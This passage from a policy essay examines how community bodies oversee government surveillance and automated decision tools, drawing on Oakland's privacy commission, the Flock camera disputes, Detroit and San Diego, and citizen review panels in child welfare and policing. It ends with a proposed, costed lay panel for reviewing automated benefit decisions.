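4. *Council vote.* After a public hearing, the council may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
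5. *Annual report.* Staff report each year on how they used the technology, any complaints, audits and breaches of the policy, and what it cost. The commission advises again, and the council repeats its weighing of costs and benefits. If it changes its mind, the city must stop using the technology.
6. *Lawsuits.* Anyone can ask a court to enforce the ordinance or a use policy. People whom the city has watched in breach of either can claim at least $1,000, or $100 for each day of the breach if that comes to more.

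The commission can't stop anything itself. The council must consider its recommendation but may reject it, and the ordinance doesn't require the council to explain why. That puts the commission no higher than placation on Arnstein's ladder. By Bovens's reasoning, the commission could still be a forum, because the council can act on its findings. The remaining question is how reliably the council does so.

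Pandey and Saxena see the wording of Oakland's ordinance as its main strength. The ordinance makes community engagement a condition that the council must meet before it can approve anything, whereas Allegheny County's account of its consultation on the child welfare tool reports engagement that the county carried out.

The test in the fourth step is vague. The ordinance gives no method for weighing a solved burglary against the tracking of thousands of drivers, or for deciding which residents count most. Someone who sues would probably find it easier to show that the council skipped a step than that it weighed the benefits wrongly. The test in the neighbouring City of Berkeley (2018) is whether a less intrusive alternative would have "similar utility", while Oakland's is whether it would be "as effective", so an alternative that worked nearly as well could block a purchase in Berkeley but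 not in Oakland.

### Nine volunteers

The commission has nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one at large and one for the mayor's representative. Its members are independent of the police but not of the politicians they advise. They are unpaid and have no full-time staff to collect information from city departments.

In 2021, the organisation Secure Justice sued the city, arguing that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had asked for. Pandey and Saxena, who call this the commission chair's lawsuit, conclude that the dispute had shifted from whether officials would listen to the community to whether they would obey the law. The ordinance specifies what staff must put in their reports but gives the commission no express power to demand more. A commissioner who wants more has to persuade the council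 or go to court, like any other resident.

Lack of staff also makes the 90-day limit more important. Some limit is reasonable, because without one a commission could block a purchase by never reaching a decision. But if the police send a long technical report to nine volunteers who meet in the evening, the police can wait for the 90 days to run out. Vacancies make this worse, and the commission's agendas for September and November 2025 both list two empty seats.

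One deadline in the ordinance works against the agency. If the commission misses its 90 days on technology the city already used when the law took effect, and the council then fails to approve the item within four meetings, the city must stop using the technology until the council decides. A city drafting a new law could apply the same rule to new purchases, although those already need approval and delay mostly hurts the department.

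The commission supports some of what the police bring to it, which gives a council more reason to take notice when the commission objects. In minutes from April 2026, members backed a report on one police tool with a motion that repeated the ordinance's test, finding that the tool's benefits outweighed its costs.

### The licence-plate cameras

Licence-plate readers photograph passing cars and compare the plates with lists of vehicles the police are looking for. An alert is an automated output about a particular car, and the officer who decides how to respond is the case reviewer.

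Oakland's camera network began with a state contract rather than a city purchase. In 2024, the California Governor's Office announced that the California Highway Patrol had hired the surveillance company Flock Safety to install about 480 cameras in Oakland and on nearby freeways (*Governor Newsom Announces Contract to Install 480 New High-Tech Cameras*). City police used about 290 of them under an agreement with the patrol, a police lieutenant told a council committee (The Oakland Observer, 2025). The cameras captured about 638 million plates in 2025, or roughly 1.75 million a day, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026).

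In autumn 2025, the police asked for the city's own contract with Flock, worth $2.25 million over two years. The contract would add as many as 40 cameras that can turn and zoom, and let the police connect cameras owned by residents and businesses. Business owners and some residents supported the plan because they expected it to reduce crime. Opponents feared that federal agencies would use the data against immigrants.

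In October, the commission voted 4–2 to advise the council against adopting the use policy that the police needed for the expansion, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. Local News Matters reported that the reason was the risk to privacy. Two commissioners, Brian Hofer and Sean Everhart, resigned soon afterwards, complaining that both the commission and the council were putting more emphasis on mass surveillance.

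The plan then stalled in the council's public safety committee, where 139 people had signed up to speak, but another committee sent it to the full council. Oakland North reported that Hofer, a former chair of the commission, sued the city in November, alleging that the police had not followed their own rules for keeping Flock's data from agencies outside California. The ordinance allows this kind of claim by making a use policy enforceable in court.

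In December 2025, the council approved the contract 7–1, with Carroll Fife casting the only vote against it (KTVU, *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*). According to Particle News, the council's conditions prohibit sharing data with immigration authorities, require independent audits every quarter and two separate approvals for any new data-sharing, and oblige the city to seek bids from other companies within 18 months.

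This resembles what happened in Amsterdam, where the city acted on advice about details and ignored the advice to stop. The commission cannot be credited with all of the conditions, because the council had also heard from many residents. A stronger rule requiring six of Oakland's eight council members to override the commission would not have changed the result, because seven voted against its advice.

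Urbach reports in *Flock cameras roll even though Oakland has yet to sign contract* that by mid-November 2026 the city had still not signed the contract, and neither the city nor Flock would explain why. The cameras kept running, probably under the Highway Patrol agreement, which The Oakland Observer says lasts until 2027. The new cameras and the link to private ones have not arrived because they depend on the contract, and some or all of the safeguards may depend on it too. Residents who wanted more cameras and residents who wanted the audits could both say they didn't get what the council had voted for.

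The law still gave opponents things that Amsterdam's welfare recipients lacked. The 638 million figure comes from the annual report that the ordinance requires. The police had to hear objections in public before the vote, and residents can see how each council member voted. The ordinance also requires the city to publish its surveillance contracts, although it has no rule for contracts the council has approved but nobody has signed.

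### Detroit's emergency exception

Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition software with DataWorks Plus in 2017 without public input or a council vote. They used it with Project Green Light, the city's network of cameras. By 2020, a coalition of civil rights groups was opposing the software at council hearings, but the council voted that September to extend the contract.

Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that the police were using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. James Tate, a council member, explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice. Pandey and Saxena argue that his answer turned a claim about race into a preference about public safety, which the council could then outvote. Their criticism of his answer is fair, but one member's remark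 doesn't show what the others thought.

In 2021, the council passed the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance, which requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. According to Pandey and Saxena, the ordinance lets the police continue or expand surveillance without approval in emergencies ("exigent circumstances"). The police decide what qualifies, and the council gives its approval in closed session. Petty called this "a predictable slippery slope".

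Some exception is necessary, because the police can't hold a public hearing while they search for a kidnapped child. Oakland's ordinance also has an exception that relies on police judgement. It applies when a law enforcement agency believes in good faith that there is a danger of death or serious injury. It also covers events of more than 10,000 people that could attract national attention, which might include a large protest.

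Oakland sets firmer limits once an emergency use has begun. The police must stop using the technology when the emergency ends, report the use to the commission at its next meeting and return the equipment within seven days, unless the council approves it or grants more time. A police department in either city could exaggerate an emergency, but Oakland's would soon have to defend its claim in public. Readers of a draft ordinance should therefore check how the exception ends and who is told afterwards, as well as how the ordinance defines an emergency.

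The two cities also differ in how they treat tools already in use. Detroit's vote applies to new technology, and the police had been using facial recognition for about four years when the ordinance passed. Oakland made its staff list the tools they already had. The commission ranked these by their potential effect on civil liberties, and staff had to submit them for review one at a time, at least one a month. Staff could keep using each tool until the council voted on it. Oakland also bans its staff from using facial recognition and predictive policing software, so no city employee there should be confirming a face match.

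The change in Detroit that most directly affects reviewers came through a lawsuit. Police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition match, and the city's 2024 settlement with him changed what officers must do with a match. An ordinance like Detroit's governs whether the police may have the software, while a rule on handling matches governs what an officer does with each result, so a person arrested later can ask whether the officer followed it. Detroit got that rule because Williams was able to sue, four years after residents had warned the council about the technology.

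### San Diego's annual vote

San Diego's procedure is similar to Oakland's. According to the City of San Diego, departments must write an impact report and a use policy, seek recommendations from a Privacy Advisory Board at a public meeting, and then get approval from the council, which weighs the benefits against the costs.

Later amendments distinguished existing technologies from new ones and exempted certain routine systems, as well as large databases that other laws already govern. According to a meeting summary on Citizen Portal, a mayoral adviser said the changes would not alter the ordinance's purpose and would avoid problems for city departments and public safety grants. The board's chair, Ike Onyenetu, asked the council to keep the 90-day review period, and privacy advocates warned against broad exemptions.

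Some exemptions are sensible, because a volunteer board that had to study every office system would have no time left for facial recognition. But the board never sees exempt systems, and a large database that looks routine when a department buys it may later supply the data for a risk score. It would be safer to end the exemption as soon as a department uses a system to pick out individuals.

KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the council used its annual review to withdraw permission for the police to use Flock's plate readers. The vote was unanimous, though a majority had voted to continue the contract five months earlier. Between the two votes, it emerged that the police had used the cameras in an internal investigation to track one of their officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly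 having an inappropriate relationship.

The police denied any misuse. They said the city's 500 cameras had helped solve 941 cases and make 706 arrests since 2023. They also said that only trained staff had access and that a weekly audit covered all searches. Council member Sean Elo-Rivera asked why nobody had told the council that the police could track people not suspected of a crime. The police chief said he did not know.

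A weekly audit can find searches that break the department's rules, but the department believed its rules allowed this one. It was up to the council to decide whether the rules should allow such searches, but the council had approved the technology without knowing about them.

San Diego's ordinance required the police to get the council's approval again on a regular date, which the council brought forward from December. It is hard to tell what else the ordinance contributed. KPBS describes news of the tracking and several hours of hostile public comment, but doesn't mention advice from the Privacy Advisory Board. The day after San Diego's vote, Santa Ana's council voted 6–0 to end its plate-reader contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Ana suspends its Flock license plate reader camera system* (2026).

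About 100 cities have switched off Flock cameras, refused new contracts or cancelled old ones, according to a crowdsourced database cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Amid Flock backlash, LAPD moves forward with license plate readers* (2026). Only 25 jurisdictions had surveillance ordinances in 2021, so public anger must explain much of the change. Oakland, which has one of the strongest ordinances, voted to expand its use of the cameras.

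A vote against a company can still leave the technology in place. Los Angeles police declined to renew their Flock agreement over concerns about immigration enforcement, but the city is preparing to install hundreds of license plate readers made by Axon. San Diego's cameras remain up for now because the city still has to agree with Flock on their removal, and because they are physically tied to equipment under a separate streetlight contract.

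### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies' records have no place for an objection to the whole system because of what they call the "legibility trap". An agency sets the categories for recording participation before anyone speaks, so the statements most likely to limit its power go unrecorded. On their account, more detailed records don't help, because the same categories leave out the same objections.

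They tested the idea on 22 documents: eight about Allegheny County's screening tool, seven about Detroit's facial recognition and seven about Oakland's ordinance. For each document, they noted whether affected people appeared in their own words, how the text described their contributions and the agency's decisions, where their views appeared, and what it left out that community groups had said elsewhere.

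They found that Oakland had partly escaped the trap, and they attribute this to four conditions:

- The law contained a binding power to refuse before any particular consultation began.
- The body overseeing the police was legally independent of them.
- The agency had to make the case for the technology.
- The agency had to account for it again every year.

The conditions are a useful checklist for a draft law, but Oakland meets them less fully than the study suggests. The council holds the binding power to refuse, while the commission can only recommend. The commission is independent of the police but sits within the city government. When the commission and the council disagreed in December 2025, the expansion went through even though all four conditions were in place. Pandey and Saxena could reply that they claimed only a partial escape and call such conditions necessary but not sufficient.

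The study's evidence can't establish that the conditions are necessary either. All four come from Oakland, where they occur together, so it cannot show which of them matters. Oakland also had experienced campaigners with legal expertise, who might have won concessions under a weaker law. Parents in St Paul blocked a prediction algorithm by organising against it. The study also overstates the contrast between the two police cases, because Detroit has required a council vote on new technology since 2021.

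Pandey and Saxena acknowledge several limits. All three cases are from the US and involve organised opposition, which many places lack. The coding is interpretive, especially the judgement about what a document leaves out. Both researchers read every document and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not publish figures on how often they agreed.

They also argue that asking people to testify and then giving no real answer is itself harmful, because it wears down their belief that speaking to the government has any point. Their main evidence is Petty, an organiser who described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning, but one person's experience cannot show how common the harm is. The remedy they suggest would still be worthwhile. Agencies would treat a failure to reply as a fault to correct, even if the system itself works well. Oakland's council could start by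 answering its own commission in writing.

### Whether the law reaches the officer who confirms the match

These laws were written mainly to control what the police acquire. An officer can still act on a wrong alert under a policy that went through every stage of review.

Oakland's ordinance does apply to individual users. The use policy must state what an officer has to do before using the technology and how the department will check that this was done, and an employee who breaks the rules can face retraining, suspension or dismissal. But enforcement depends on somebody finding the breach. The annual report is the most likely place to find one, though one such report shows how little these reports can contain.

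In 2024, Oakland police used CrimeTracer, a search engine that officers use during investigations to look up people, vehicles and places in police records from many agencies. The department's report on it appeared in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) more than ten months after the year ended.

| What a resident might ask | What the report on 2024 contains |
|---|---|
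| How often did officers use it? | 423 accounts made 204,750 searches, about 484 each |
| Did each search have a proper purpose? | The department carried out no internal audit |
| Did anyone misuse it? | Staff knew of no investigation into misuse |
| What race were the people searched for? | The department could not say, and asked the commission to waive the requirement |
| How often did a search point to the wrong person? | Nothing, and the ordinance does not ask |

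As evidence that the software works, the report also describes five investigations in which a search helped to identify a suspect. A council weighing benefits against harms would learn that officers find the tool useful, but nothing about innocent people who came under suspicion because of it. The absence of known misuse is weak reassurance because the department did not look for any.

Vallejo, another Californian city, does check its officers' searches. Its police carry out about 20,000 Flock searches a year, according to *Vallejo Police Oversight Commission mulls Flock surveillance tech* (Hanson, 2026). For an internal audit, staff randomly pick 30 searches from three months of data, which would contain about 5,000. If one search in 100 were improper, the sample would have only about a one-in-four chance of including any of the 50 improper searches.

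The auditors check whether the officer entered a case number and other required details. The most recent audit found no breaches of policy but did find problems with documentation, which the department attributed to training. The audit doesn't test whether the officer looked at the photograph and compared the plate before acting, so an officer who stopped the wrong car could still pass with a valid case number.

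Oakland would not need a new law to find out how officers check alerts. At the annual vote, the council can require changes to a use policy, and the commission can propose them. The policy could make officers record how they checked each alert before stopping a car. The annual report could then say how many alerts officers received, how many they rejected and how many stops were mistakes. The commission, instead of the police, could draw the sample for the audit.

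This would need paid staff. Reading 200 searches at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. One employee could do that in less than a week, but it is a lot to ask of volunteers who already have trouble getting documents. Pandey and Saxena recommend that governments fund independent review for this reason.

Even with better audits, the commission may learn that an officer broke the rules without learning what happened to them, because the ordinance lets the police leave confidential personnel information out of the annual report. Residents can sue over a breach, but the ordinance directs these claims at the city and its departments, and drivers rarely find out who looked up their plates. Oakland's procedure never requires the officer who acted on an alert to explain that decision to the commission or the driver.

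## Community members who re-examine individual cases

Several American public services, including child protection, foster care and policing, let volunteers check the work of caseworkers and police officers by reading individual case files. Some also let volunteers question the official who handled the case. These review bodies were not set up in response to AI, but an agency could copy much of their procedure to review officials who use AI scores to make decisions.

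### Child protection panels

Volunteers have evaluated American child protection agencies under federal law since 1996. States must set up citizen review panels to receive grants under the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act (CAPTA), according to the UNC School of Government's *New Citizen Review Panels for North Carolina's Child Welfare System*. The Administration for Children and Families gives the detailed rules in *CAPTA, Citizen Review Panels*, a chapter of the federal policy manual. A state needs at least three panels, or one if it receives the smallest grant. Each panel examines the agencies' policies and practices, and reviews specific cases "where appropriate". Congress intended states to give panels whatever information the panels consider necessary, including confidential files. Members may not disclose anything that identifies a case, even to a government official, and states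 must have civil penalties for members who do.

The words "where appropriate" allow a panel to review only policies, but then it can't tell whether caseworkers followed them. North Carolina used local teams as its panels from 1997, and these teams read selected active cases and the files of children who had died. The state's newer panels examine policies and procedures and can ask local teams for data, according to the state health department's page *Citizen Review Panels*.

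Panel members must broadly represent the community and include people with expertise in child abuse, but states don't have to include anyone from a family the agency has dealt with. Under New York's law, the governor and legislative leaders choose 13 volunteers for each panel. The law bars anyone who works for a public agency that delivers child welfare services directly. Such a panel is independent of the caseworkers, but it might have no members who have been through an investigation.

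Federal rules require Wisconsin's child welfare department to respond in writing to a panel's annual report within six months and describe whether or how it will adopt the recommendations, according to a memo from the Wisconsin Legislature. Wisconsin publishes the reports and the replies. Oakland's council is not required to reply to its privacy commission in this way.

### Foster care boards

Volunteers on the Oregon Citizen Review Board review the cases of children in foster care. The chief justice of the state's supreme court appoints them, and the board belongs to the court system, so the caseworkers' managers don't control it. The board invites parents, foster parents, lawyers and the caseworker to each review. Members check, for example, whether the caseworker has been visiting the child and whether the family is receiving the services recommended in its assessments.

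This comes closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than anything in Amsterdam or Oakland, because outsiders can ask a named caseworker about a particular family while the parents are in the room. It is also large, with roughly 4,000 case reviews a year. Other states have their own versions. In Kentucky, board members meet family members as well as reading the file, according to *Enhancing the Foster Care Review Process* (Bryan, Collins-Camargo and Rhee, 2010). Iowa HHS, the state's health department, calls its monthly boards a less formal forum for hearing how families are getting on.

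Foster care boards look mainly at what should happen next. Oregon's boards judge whether the current plan and services are right for the child, and they take up a case only after the child has left home. A parent who thinks a risk score led to the removal would probably not meet the screener who relied on it at a board review.

### Akron's police board

Akron, Ohio, has a nine-member Citizens' Police Oversight Board under a voter-approved city charter. Its independent police auditor, Anthony Finnell, reads every case in which an officer used force and then works with the board on recommendations, according to News 5 Cleveland's *How you can help oversee use-of-force cases involving Akron Police*. The city and the police have 45 days to respond. Members receive $300 for a monthly meeting of about two hours and also do committee work.

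The board's chair, Kemp Boyd, says that it has reviewed more than 300 complaints and that the city has agreed with about 97% of its findings. That rate is far higher than Amsterdam's Participation Council had, but it covers every finding, including any that cleared the officer. If the board had cleared officers in 285 of 300 cases and found fault in 15, the city could have rejected nine of those 15 criticisms and still agreed with 97% of the findings. Boyd's figure doesn't show how often the board found fault or how often the city accepted its criticism.

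Finnell's account of the board's follow-up is more informative. He found that a previous auditor had made almost the same recommendations as he had, and that earlier police chiefs had ignored them. His office now checks what has happened to each recommendation. If the city rejects one, he presses for an explanation but doesn't argue further. The board is also building a public database of cases, recommendations and follow-ups, which could show residents what makes up the 97%.

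### Whether review changes what staff do

There is little research on community members who re-examine individual cases. In *Civic Engagement or Token Participation*, Bryan (2008) knew of only two published studies of child protection panels, twelve years after a federal law created them. Both studies had methodological limitations. They found that people thought panels were more effective when the panel and the agency communicated more.

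Bryan, Jones and Lawson (2010), in *Key features of effective citizen-state child welfare partnerships*, surveyed 426 panel members and 42 panel coordinators. They compared features of the panels, such as how well information flowed from the state and how much members governed themselves, with opinions of how effective the panels were. People who volunteer for a panel want to believe that it works, and the researchers did not ask caseworkers whether they had changed anything.

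Palusci, Yager and Covington (2010) make a stronger claim in *Effects of a Citizens Review Panel in Preventing Child Maltreatment Fatalities*. They examined reviews of the deaths of children already known to child protection services, and report a causal relationship between panel review and a fall in deaths from maltreatment. If they are right, this matters more than any survey. But such deaths are rare and depend on much besides caseworkers' judgement, so a fall in their number doesn't show what caseworkers did differently. A panel that studies deaths also learns about children the agency failed to protect, but very little about families it investigated without good reason.

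The Arizona Auditor General's *Foster Care Review Board* reports that the judges and commissioners surveyed thought foster care review boards added value. The auditor also found that more of the boards' reports needed to arrive in time for court hearings.

None of this shows that caseworkers read a file more carefully because a volunteer may read it later. The laboratory experiments on accountability give some reason to expect that they do, but the larger Ugandan clinic trial suggests the effect would be modest.

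### Representatives who advise on the system

In June 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, published *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program* (Lenhart, 2026). It proposes that federal agencies recruit, train and pay people who have been subject to AI decisions, such as workers screened by hiring software. These "decision subject representatives" would advise on AI systems instead of reviewing individual cases. They would help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, choose and test systems, and help the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for particular uses of AI. They would consider questions such as what error rate is acceptable, what counts as an AI incident and how people should be able to contest a decision.

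The model is the Patient Representative Program of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). During the AIDS epidemic, patients demanded a say in how companies tested drugs, and the FDA began working with them in 1988. The first patient representative joined an FDA advisory committee by 1993, and Congress wrote the arrangement into law in 2012. There are now more than 200 representatives. The FDA makes them temporary federal employees, trains them in its procedures and covers their travel and lost salary. The FDA says they also get access to confidential information. FDA employees told researchers that patients ask questions nobody else would have raised.

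Lenhart acknowledges that the programme has had problems. Patients usually advise on one drug, so they find it hard to raise issues that affect many drugs. Some complain that they never learn whether their advice made a difference. *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process*, a Federation of American Scientists paper that draws on interviews with 30 current and former committee members, found that some committees have no patient representative and that some representatives can't vote.

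The same document describes the approval of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA's advisers voted 7–3 against it because the evidence of benefit was too weak, but the FDA approved it anyway. An advocacy group had brought hundreds of patients, relatives and supporters to speak at the advisers' meeting, and many people thought their moving testimony had outweighed the data. The speakers were members of the public, not trained representatives, so the case is better evidence about crowded hearings than about the programme.

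Community representatives can have financial conflicts of interest. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings of FDA drug committees between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an organisation that took money from drug companies. At about 11%, the organisation took money from the company whose drug the committee was judging, and the committee often wasn't told. The true shares are probably higher because donor records are incomplete. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties changed anyone's vote.

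Advocacy groups for claimants or jobseekers could come to depend on AI companies in the same way. Lenhart's draft legal text directs agencies to explore ways of finding people with little or no financial interest in the companies that supply the systems. That might not exclude someone whose charity takes money from those companies but who receives none personally. The agency should ask about payments to both the person and their charity, and publish the answers.

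Stanford Health Care, a hospital system, has tried something similar for AI. In *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) describe its patient representatives and conclude that involving them is feasible and valuable despite the technical material. Some of the representatives co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent evaluation.

Representatives are well placed to discuss how many wrongful flags an agency should accept to catch one more fraud, a question that reading case files can't settle. But a representative who never sees a file won't discover whether caseworkers are approving flags without opening the documents. An agency that uses AI to judge people needs to know both, and representatives would give better advice if they could read the findings of a panel that checks cases.

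### A panel for automated decisions

The parts of such a panel already exist in child protection, foster care and policing. The design below adapts them to the hypothetical benefits office, where software flags 2,000 applications a year and ten reviewers decide on them.

1. *Draw closed cases at random.* Someone outside the programme draws 200 flagged files, as for the office's annual blind check, and staff know in advance that the panel may read any of theirs. A child welfare office should add reports that screeners closed and that someone later repeated, to bring in more of the children it missed. The members should not know which files those are, or they will expect to find a mistake.
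2. *Remove identities.* A clerk takes out names, addresses and reference numbers and gives each reviewer a code. An analyst uses the separately stored group data to compare the panel's findings between groups.
3. *Give each file to three readers.* They work separately. Each reads the application and documents and notes what they would have wanted to check, then opens the software's output, the reviewer's decision and the reviewer's reasons. They record whether the reasons fit the documents, whether the reviewer overlooked anything, and whether the reviewer had the time and information to do better.
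4. *Question the reviewer.* If at least two readers see a fault, the panel sends written questions through the clerk, and the reviewer answers before the panel reaches a finding. Without this step the panel would only be auditing paperwork, and the reviewer would never have to explain anything.
5. *Require a written reply.* The office has 45 days, as in Akron, to say whether it accepts each finding, why, and what it will change. If someone may have wrongly lost a benefit, 45 days is too long, and the office should send the case to an appeal reviewer within two weeks. Any finding without a reply goes to the elected council.
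6. *Report the results.* Each reviewer receives the findings on their own files, including the favourable ones. The public sees totals for the whole office, with the office's rate of agreement shown separately for files where the panel found fault.

The panel decides whether the reviewer did the job properly, while the trained staff who do the blind check decide whether the refusal was correct under the eligibility rules. A reviewer can reach the right answer without opening the file, and the blind check would not detect that.

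### How much work it is

If three members each spend 30 minutes on every file, reviewing 200 files a year takes 300 hours. Divided among twelve members, that would be 50 files and 25 hours each.

The 12 places could go to four people the software wrongly flagged, four who missed out on a benefit they were entitled to, and four residents chosen by lot. Each of the 200 files would then have one reader from each group.

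Using three readers is a compromise between accuracy and time. If each reader judges a file correctly 80% of the time and readers make their mistakes independently, a majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. Five readers would raise that to 94% but would need 500 hours instead of 300. Independence is a generous assumption, because members who share a blind spot will miss the same things however many of them read the file.

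Besides reading time, the figures below assume eight hours of training a year for each member, four two-hour meetings, and 20-minute discussions of 50 files on which the readers disagree.

| Task | Members' hours a year |
|---|---|
| Reading 200 files | 300 |
| Training | 96 |
| Discussing 50 files | 50 |
| Meetings | 96 |
| Total | 542 |

That is about 45 hours per member, nearly twice the reading time alone. At $30 an hour, the office would pay its members about $16,000 a year in total.

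The office would also need staff to prepare the files. Removing identities from 200 files takes 100 hours at 30 minutes each. If the panel questions reviewers about 40 files and each answer takes half an hour, the reviewers spend another 20 hours, or two each. In 2014, Oregon had 24 staff to support 300 volunteers and about 4,000 reviews a year, or one employee for roughly every 170 reviews. At that ratio, this panel would need a little more than one full-time employee. A part-time post might be enough, because Oregon has to arrange meetings with families, which takes more work than sending out files. An agency that budgets only for the volunteers will repeat Oakland's mistake. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Citizen Review Panels*, written while Washington was considering a law on such panels, listed staffing, training and a clear way of choosing members among the things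 they need.

### Privacy

People who apply for a benefit don't expect their neighbours to read their bank statements. Removing names helps, but someone may still recognise a family with five children and a father who lost his arm at the local factory. An office in a small town could exchange files with a panel in another district. Panel members should read files in a secure system that doesn't let them keep copies, and return any file about someone they think they know.

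Lay people on American child protection panels handle files at least as sensitive as benefits files, under a legal duty of secrecy with penalties for breaking it. In Oregon, the volunteers also meet the families. These panels are authorized by statute, and a benefits office would also need clear legal authority before showing anyone's file to outsiders.

Agencies could let applicants keep their files out of the draw. Some of those most afraid of the authorities would probably opt out, and the panel would then see fewer of the cases that most need checking. The office should publish how many people opted out, and from which groups. Some child abuse files can't be made decent to circulate, however heavily they are edited, so only a small group of specially trained members should read them.

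### Expertise

Community members would need to know the rules to decide whether someone was legally entitled to a benefits payment. They need much less training to see that a refusal letter gives "no proof of address" as the reason when there is a tenancy agreement in the file. The FDA works with harder material and doesn't require a scientific or medical background, although it does look for people who know about the disease and can consider complex information.

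The panel will still need an adviser who can explain the rules. In Akron, a professional auditor reads each case before the board does. That saves time, but if the auditor's opinion comes with the file, members may defer to it much as reviewers defer to a score. The adviser should answer factual questions at any time but give an opinion only after the three readers have recorded theirs.

The office can also test the panel's consistency by secretly giving ten of the 200 files to a second set of three readers and checking how often the two sets agree. If they agree on six of the ten, the findings on single files are too unreliable to justify criticising anyone, and the members need better training or clearer questions. The extra reading takes 15 hours.

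### Prejudice among members

Lay members could be more prejudiced than the officials they check, so a claimant from an unpopular group has good reason to fear a panel of neighbours. In the Dutch experiments on teachers' contracts, members of the public were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched an ethnic stereotype, but civil servants were not.

Having three readers instead of one reduces the risk of prejudice only modestly. If one in four members were prejudiced against a claimant's nationality, a single reader would be prejudiced in 25% of such files, and a majority of three readers would be in about 16%. Removing names does more, as long as the clerk also removes other details that point to a nationality, such as a foreign school or the use of an interpreter. But the panel sometimes needs those details, for example when the reviewer refused a claimant for not answering a letter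 in a language the claimant could not read.

If panel members excuse thin reasons twice as often when the applicant is foreign, the analyst who holds the group data can detect this by comparing groups, provided that the sample has enough foreign applicants. The published report should include the comparison, because the panel's findings should be open to the same scrutiny as the reviewers' decisions.

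A limit on the panel's power also protects unpopular claimants. The panel can send a doubtful refusal to an appeal reviewer, but it can't take a benefit away from someone a reviewer approved. If the panel thinks a reviewer was too generous, it should tell the reviewer and include the finding in the totals, but the claimant should keep the benefit.

### Pressure on staff

Elected judges gave harsher sentences as a vote approached, and reviewers might likewise change their decisions to suit a panel. That pressure is lower because the panel doesn't know who the reviewers are, reads only closed files, judges how the reviewers worked and not how the case turned out, and can't discipline anyone. Managers should not use a single finding in an appraisal.

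Staff have a better objection: panel members get 30 minutes to find what the reviewer missed in six. When panel members record that the reviewer lacked time or information, the finding should go to the manager responsible for the caseload, who should have to reply in writing. If 30 of the panel's 40 criticisms go to the manager, the reviewers will have the panel's support and evidence that they need more time or information.

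Reviewers may also assume that volunteers come only to find fault. In an annual report, the head of Oregon's programme wrote that its volunteers see excellent casework every month. Caseworkers seldom hear such praise from outside their office. A panel that reports good work as carefully as bad will get honest answers more easily.
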